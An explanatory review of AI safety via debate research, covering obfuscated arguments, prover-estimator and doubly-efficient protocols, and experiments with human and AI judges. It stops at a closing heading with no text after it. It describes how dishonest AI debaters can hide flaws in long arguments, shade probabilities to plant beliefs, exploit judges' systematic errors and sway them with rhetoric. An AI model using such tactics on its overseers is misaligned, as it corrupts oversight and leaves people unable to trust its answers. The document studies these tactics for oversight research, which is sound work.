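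Suppose one step in Alice's 1,000-step argument is flawed. Bob is certain that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way, but he has to challenge a step without knowing which one is flawed. He picks a sound step 999 times in 1,000, and the judge sides with Alice. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, lying earns Alice an average of 0.998 points per debate. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, Bob and the judge would have to check 950 different steps. Developers could penalize Alice far more heavily for a proven lie, but they would catch one only about once in a thousand debates, and an honest debater would receive the same penalty whenever the judge mistakenly found a lie.

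Factoring is a more concrete example. Computers can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater might beat this particular argument by explaining to the judge why factoring is hard. They saw no similar way to expose the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates, and thought a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. However, they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

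### Why not distrust long arguments?

The judge can't reject every argument with many steps, because a true claim may need many steps too. A single invalid line could ruin Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof checker Lean can check every line. Nobody can check a thousand judgments about physics, history or law that way.

Two cases can look almost identical to the judge. In the first, an honest Alice presents 1,000 sound steps, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them must be wrong, though he can't say which. In the second, a dishonest Alice presents 999 sound steps and one bad one, and an honest Bob says the same thing. If the judge starts out thinking the cases equally likely, then checks one random step and finds it sound, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.97%. After she has checked 500 steps and found them all sound, it is still 33%.

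Small doubts also add up. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps and the doubts are independent, she should be only 37% sure that all the steps are correct. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step, a level they considered unreasonable to expect.

An expert may have reached her answer by recognizing a pattern from years of experience, not by working through these steps. She may then have to construct a much longer argument for someone who lacks her concepts. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that experts are justified in being confident about many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A judge who rejects all long arguments is safe from obfuscation, but she also rejects many things that experts know.

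### Writing out every step

One fix is to require steps so simple that Bob can check each one himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is aimed at tasks like drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Alice writes out her complete reasoning. Bob predicts what a human would say at each step and points to any step a human would reject. The judge examines only that step.

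In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob now reads all of them and finds the flaw. "Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. As the reasoning gets longer, the honest debater's effort grows only moderately, even if the liar has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow.

People don't always agree, so the paper also gives a version for uncertain judgments. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes to a question. She and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the debate uses, so neither can control it. If Bob thinks her probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then collects many human answers to that question and checks whether Alice was off by more than a permitted margin.

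The number of human answers needed is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and it can be enormous. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a formula for this number, which depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer. Even if the final probability can shift by no more than the errors themselves, settling one challenge takes about 20 million human answers. A practical system might need far fewer, since that figure comes from a conservative proof.

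Holland and colleagues showed that Alice can also use the permitted margin to give the judge hints about an unrelated question. She does this by shading her probabilities at every step, too slightly to lose the debate. Each hint is small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The judge reaches the right verdict but may still come away with a belief that Alice chose. Checking for consistent shading across many steps reduces this influence but gives the judge more work.

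The larger difficulty is having to write out everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may answer a question quickly using its own concepts, while the version a person could follow has too many steps for the model to produce. The debaters then have to go back to splitting large claims into smaller ones and exploring only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

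### Making Alice bet against Bob

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who splits the claim, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. They first published the method in 2025, with a mistake in one definition that affected the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects it and works as follows:

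1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities labels each part true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns these labels into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
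5. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. When the parts are small enough, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small payment at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

Suppose the 1,000 steps from before are the parts of a single split. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, which is consistent. Alice picks a step and bets that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 points 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing from a lie that won 99.9% of debates under the old rules.

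Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, with her abilities, can't tell them from the truth and so can't profit by betting against them. Computer scientists call this computational indistinguishability. The probabilities don't have to match the truth, which Bob may be unable to find out. Similarly, a bookmaker who can't predict who will win only needs odds that no customer knows enough to beat.

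The proof constructs these probabilities by starting with equal odds for every combination of true and false parts. Whenever one of Alice's possible bets would profit on average, the odds are adjusted to remove that profit. After a limited number of corrections, no bet earns more than a chosen small amount, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But nobody can do this for a hard question, because each correction requires the right answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, and developers have to hope that training finds him.

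An honest Alice needs a different protection, because Bob might lie consistently for many rounds and make her lose her bets. The stakes therefore rise each round. Eventually, either Bob returns to the truth or a human judges the remaining part. Alice's gain in that round outweighs all her earlier losses, as long as her argument isn't too fragile.

### How fragile an argument can be

The revised paper measures fragility with a number, ρ (rho). Suppose each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of differing from what Alice says. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is never more than ρ times ε, however the errors combine. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

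In an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. Even if Alice is honest, Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only a tenth of a percentage point on any step, so Alice can win almost nothing by exposing him. If the designers have set the stakes for a much lower ρ, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their rules can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one, but a liar still can't gain on average from a fragile argument.

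An argument from many studies can be much sturdier. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the debaters have agreed to accept the majority's verdict. At least 15 of the 60, or one in four, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If the majority verdict is false, checking one favorable study at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one, and the chance that ten such checks find none is less than 6%.

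The method has substantial drawbacks. Part of Bob's work grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed advantage also shrinks by a factor of ρ each round, so after five rounds with ρ equal to 4 it is 1/4,096 of a point, and training has to detect a difference that small. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he must keep adapting as she learns. Alice and Bob must also have similar abilities, since a stronger Alice could hide errors that Bob has no way to suspect.

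*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kinds of questions. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with a higher chance for parts that matter more to the conclusion. They repeat this until a human can judge what is left. Bob needs to know how the parts support the conclusion, but not which of them are false.

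Suppose each claim rests on a majority of nine parts, Alice says six of them are true, and the debate goes through five rounds. The bottom level then has 59,049 claims. Two of the six parts would have to be false to overturn each majority, so ρ is 3, and a lie at the top has at least a 1 in 3⁵, or 1 in 243, chance of losing each debate. About 730 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch the lie with 95% probability. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

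Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what humans would say about a step is to ask them. An honest Bob and the judge must together examine a number of steps that grows in proportion to ρ multiplied by itself once per round. For the fragile argument with 1,000 steps, that number is on the order of 1,000, so better debate rules alone can't solve the problem. Bob might do better if he could exploit the limits of Alice's abilities, or if researchers knew more about how people reach their judgments.

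Removing the opponent doesn't avoid the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a method that uses a single AI system, but it requires either a form of stability or a simple algebraic pattern in the human judgments. Stability here means that the result holds even when a small fraction of those judgments are wrong. There is little reason to expect people's judgments to follow the algebraic pattern.

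### Which real questions qualify

According to the revised prover-estimator paper, stability should hold in much of empirical science and law, where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, but not in mathematical proofs. The table applies the same test to some everyday examples, and its entries are rough judgments.

| Question | What the argument needs | Stable enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a drug work, if 60 of 90 studies say so? | Most of the studies to be right | Yes |
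| Does it work, if 50 of 99 say so? | All 50 to be right | No |
| Was a suspect in the city that night? | Most of several witnesses, cameras and phone records to be right | Probably |
| Is a theorem true? | Every step to be valid | No, but Lean can check it |
| Will a rocket reach orbit? | Thousands of parts to work | Only if most have backups |

Many public disputes mix these types, so debaters could split them up, proving the mathematical parts in Lean and using debate for the rest. An honest debater also needs only one sturdy argument. For example, someone who argues that a policing policy reduced crime could replace a long chain of causes with comparisons from many cities.

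The debaters must also agree on a sound rule for combining the evidence. Suppose the 33 inoculation experiments from one research group might share a flaw. If Alice has to defend each experiment as sound, Bob can easily catch such a flaw because it would appear in all of them. But if the debaters have agreed only to count favorable results, she can win without anyone examining the flaw. No rule helps if people consistently misjudge the small claims at the end of the debate.

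Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledged in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In a reply to their summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it didn't solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the new rules reject both. She cited a model that has learned to translate a language just by reading it. The model may know what a sentence means without having a short, sturdy argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language. Debate gives truths of this kind little or no advantage over falsehoods.

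Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One was that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, and she granted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The other was that researchers might find rules that reveal whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Someone who understands a proof would usually notice a flaw in it, while someone who claims that a huge range contains no factors wouldn't notice if the claim were wrong.

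There is little evidence on how often obfuscation works. Irving said in the same discussion that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, which leaves the physics debates as the main direct evidence. Barnes wanted tests with well-trained judges who study each case closely, and a standard of near-perfect reliability instead of a small improvement over a baseline. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. The liar could offer a different valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural for a textbook. Such questions could show how often honest debaters can find a sturdy argument when checking the logic isn't enough.

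## Does debate lead human judges to the right answer?

The experiments with human judges test a simpler procedure than the one in the proofs. Each debater writes a few short speeches, without narrowing the dispute to a single step. The judge reads everything and chooses between two answers, one of which is right. The experiments measure whether ordinary readers choose the right answer more often after hearing from both sides. They were not designed to test how judges handle obfuscated arguments. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

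### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies testing whether short debates help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one nor two rounds of argument made people more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but gave the judges more to learn. The debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Because the stories were fiction, judges began with almost no information about which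 answer was right, and in 91% of debates their first probability was between 45% and 55%.

People served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the consultancies began months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of people.

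Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, like the well-informed rival in Milgrom and Roberts's model. When debates ended in a mistake, the honest debater had often overlooked useful evidence. In a quarter of these cases, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. This may help explain why Parrish's short debates failed.

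Judges also earned a score based on the probability they gave to the right answer. Always saying 50% and stopping at once would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. A small penalty for each extra round accounts for at most 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges who questioned a consultant were right three times out of four, but they were so sure of their wrong answers that they would have scored better on average by always saying 50%.

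When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate worked no better than consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges in consultancies were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. The conspiracy experiments showed that newer models are better at arguing for false claims, so this weakness now protects judges less.

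*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one people judged sessions on 47 questions. They got 60% right when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% when they heard from a consultant, and 88% when they read a debate. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve on that. Most of the remaining mistakes happened because the honest debater picked poor quotations, so better debaters might have raised accuracy further.

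### When the debaters become more persuasive

Debaters who are better at finding evidence may also be better at hiding it. If a tool is asymmetric, judges' accuracy should stay the same or rise as the people or systems using it become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament with AI judges. They created 20 debaters of differing skill from four language models, mainly by varying how many drafts each could choose from. They rated the debaters with Elo, the system used in chess, giving each one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. A debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%.

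Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. So when copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate with a more skilled model. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing from more drafts helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

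Khan and colleagues suggest that AI companies had already trained their models to argue well for right answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. This may explain the consultancy result, but the debate result also depends on the opponent. A consultant can choose from 16 drafts the one that best avoids an awkward passage. A dishonest debater can do the same, but the honest debater can also choose from 16 drafts and send the one that quotes the passage.

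The result depended heavily on quotations that the judge could trust. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because debaters could invent parts of the story. The AI judge did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. So most of the truth advantage came from the verified evidence, and the debaters' arguments helped the side that was wrong.

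The same pattern may hold with human judges. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, the human debaters were much more skilled than GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, though either change could be due to chance. Picking the best of 16 drafts applies only mild optimization pressure compared with training a model to win, and in the tournament the gains leveled off at about 16 drafts.

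### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike judges who know nothing about a story, people who judge public disputes often start with a right answer that they could be talked out of. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them about 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Participants gave an answer, took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The AI systems had relevant papers to cite.

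Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The paper's summary reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant, who lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among people with mainstream views and raised it by 5 among skeptics.

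The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, at 64.2% and 62.0% before the debates, so most of these claims evidently didn't divide them. The experiment is good evidence that debate helps people who have views on a subject, but it provides less evidence about whether debate can overturn a belief someone is committed to.

The detailed results imply that a lone consultant had almost no truth advantage. Judges' accuracy rose 22.0 points (from 61.9% to 83.9%) when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell 23.5 points (from 60.9% to 37.4%) when it argued for the wrong one, making it a nearly symmetric tool. When the consultant disagreed with judges, it changed the minds of 75% if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. But most judges had started with the right answer, so the consultant had more opportunities to mislead judges than to correct them.

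Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up developing them because they seemed unworkable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each. There was no hidden story and no tool for verifying quotations. Each person judged one session, choosing between the two statements before and after it.

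Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right the first time and 53 (57.6%) the second. Among the 80 who talked with a consultant, the number fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%).

| | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

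Debate corrected people no more often than consultancy did, but it rarely led anyone to abandon a right answer. Rahman's participants with mainstream views followed the same pattern, going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent seems to help mainly by giving people who are right a reason to keep their answer. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68), although it made them no more accurate.

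The debate group happened to start with fewer right answers. On final answers alone, the debate group was 9 points more accurate, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. Accuracy of 57.6% is also well below that in the story experiments. People who began with a false picture of the whole topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft has ever existed, improved from 20% to 44%, still worse than guessing. In another experiment, the final question covered a related point that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 58.4% on that question, compared with 50.6% on the one people had answered beforehand, so it remains unclear whether what they learned carried over.

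### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models that were generally weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. The results were mixed.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

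Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were clearly larger than chance would produce. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little to what they knew but could still confuse them.

The researchers then instructed the judges to start from either a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o but made no real difference for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude judges became slightly more accurate if their starting belief was true and less accurate if it was false, so each group took the same debate as support for what it already believed. The researchers had told the models both to hold a belief and to give it up if the debate was convincing enough, and the results may differ partly because the models balanced those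 instructions differently.

### Rhetoric inside a debate

A debater can also try to win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the quiz experiments, tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Two AI debaters who knew the story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to include one of four rhetorical devices: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which means opening with a claim that influences how judges see the rest. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

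Rhetoric in this experiment was a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense. On average, a rhetorical device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for individual devices were between 7 and 11 points, but each group was too small to show that any single device worked.

The researchers' method of selecting debates probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the side with the device and none changed in the other direction. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. A debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, so this selection is somewhat realistic.

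The second, more serious feature is that the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new material. In a real debate, an opponent could point out a fallacy or tell the judge that a long speech contained nothing new. That could matter a lot, because participants who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side only 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

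Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the one from rhetoric, but it may reflect the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. The two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 50%, though the researchers had chosen the innocent suspects whom earlier readers most often blamed. The experiment had no consultancy and no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt the judges' accuracy.

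### Asking several judges

If a single judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several and take the majority vote. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly and they decide independently. A majority vote of three people is then right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven 71%. But if something about the question misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance, adding judges makes the result worse. A vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of seven 29%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly argues that a procedure can correct for random errors in people's answers by asking enough of them, but needs some other protection against errors that people make consistently.

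In the story experiments, combining several judges' verdicts removed most of the mistakes. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Weighting by confidence made sense because judges who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time.

Carro and colleagues did something similar, sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiments. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result for human judges in the paper. Weighting gave the right answer in only two more groups than majority voting, both before and after the debate, so the debate helped equally under both methods.

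In one experiment, discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. Reading the debate raised the 127 participants' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. They then talked it over for three to ten minutes, after which their accuracy was 62.2%. Seven people had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six had switched from wrong to right.

Groups of AI judges sometimes did worse than that. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three, outvoted judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right gave in more often even though they had started out more confident. In panels of three, the difference could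 be due to chance after accounting for the judges' confidence. The model may also just have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more stubbornly. Requiring the panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different invented backgrounds. Outvoted judges in mixed panels of seven gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds caused the reversal.

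*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as Carro and colleagues describe it, shows that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. It proposes varied juries as a partial remedy and stresses that what matters is the worst claim a debater could steer the argument toward, not the average one. This is a serious problem for the debates in the proofs, because a dishonest debater who knew which small points people consistently misjudge could try to make the debate end on one of them. Neither Carro's assigned statements nor Khan's reading questions gave debaters that freedom, so neither experiment shows how well a jury would resist this tactic.

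### Why the results differ

The main experiments that compared debate with consultancy gave quite different results.

| Debaters and subject | Evidence the debaters could supply | Judges beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on unread stories | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, on unread stories | Verified quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
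| GPT-4-Turbo, on unread stories | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 claims | Citations of papers | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on science claims | Only what the model knew | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Hidden information explains much of the variation. When the judge knows nothing about a story and can trust the quotations, she learns something from nearly every speech. Even consultancy raised accuracy well above what people achieved alone, probably because a liar who has to quote the real text reveals part of it. On COVID-19 and the science topics, judges had no comparable way to verify what they read, and a lone consultant did not help them on average. Most real disputes are more like these, because the evidence is scattered over many sources and some of what an expert knows is hard to cite. Khan and colleagues expect useful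 forms of debate to depend on evidence that judges can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources, and their test without quotations supports this.

Judges' prior beliefs change what debate has to do. Judges of the stories had no prior view, so debate only had to inform them. In the later experiments, about half of the judges or more started with the right answer, and much of debate's benefit came from keeping them from abandoning it. Few people in these experiments cared deeply about being right. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and Rahman and colleagues used claims on which skeptics did almost as well as everyone else.

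The choice of baseline also matters. A consultant who is wrong half the time is meant as a worst case, and few people would knowingly keep using such a bad adviser. In Rahman's experiment, judges ended up right 83.9% of the time with a truthful consultant, 37.4% with a deceptive one and 70.1% after a debate. If those figures held for any mix of truthful and deceptive advice, a single adviser would beat debate whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. Many AI systems do better than that on ordinary factual questions. But on questions that nobody can check, users don't know how often their adviser is right, and whoever controls it can make it wrong more often without telling them.

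## Does debate work with AI judges, and does training on it reward honesty?

Training a model on debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so an AI would have to judge most of the debates. The judge would often be weaker than the debaters, since developers may want an older model they already trust to supervise a new one. Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested gained little from debate or became less accurate, so the results with human judges may not carry over to AI judges.

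### Weaker models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of debate on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges that were mostly weaker models. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included questions about math, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

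Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But consultancy is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also let the judges answer without any help. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although they all did better still when they could read the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 gained somewhat from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

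Longer debates didn't help. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan's tournament.

Debate looked more useful when Gemini could choose which answer to defend. It chose the right one for 84% of the text questions with no hidden article. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When Gemini faced an opponent, the judge rejected its wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more of its right ones. This may still be better for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

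### When a critic helps

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format in which no model has to defend an assigned answer. One copy of a strong model solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model from the same company then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added math problems.

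The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score on a 100-point scale. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is right 60.8% of the time but scores 38.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its defense | Debate |
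|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
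| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the first five pairings tested, which covered puzzles and programming, and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models on programming shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

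On math, consultancy was worse than showing the judge only the solution, because the solver's defense persuaded judges to accept errors. For gpt-oss, debate only undid that damage. Debate was clearly better than the solution alone in four of the eight pairings.

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic had to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, perhaps because it relied on the critic's opinion instead.

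A developer could test for these conditions before using debate. The critic and the judge would separately classify the same solutions to a sample of problems with known answers, similar to those the tool will be used on, and the developer would compare their scores. The developer would then read some of the debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Testing whether a model is better at checking solutions than producing them is not a good substitute for comparing the critic with the judge, because every debater was better at checking, including those whose judges gained nothing.

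Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues called the rule a well-supported hypothesis rather than an established law. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the results equally well.

Evidence also suggests that the judges relied too much on the critic. With the larger Qwen models on programming, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues thought the judges were probably often just accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

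That is acceptable if the critic is honest and well informed. In these experiments the critic was free to agree with the solver, and nobody had trained it to win. A reader objected that the setup was closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The reader also worried that macro-F1 favored debate. Accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points, so the choice of measure alone doesn't explain the gains.

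Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. For checking a finished answer, one independent critique seems to provide nearly all the benefit of a full debate and takes less computation.

### What training for approval teaches

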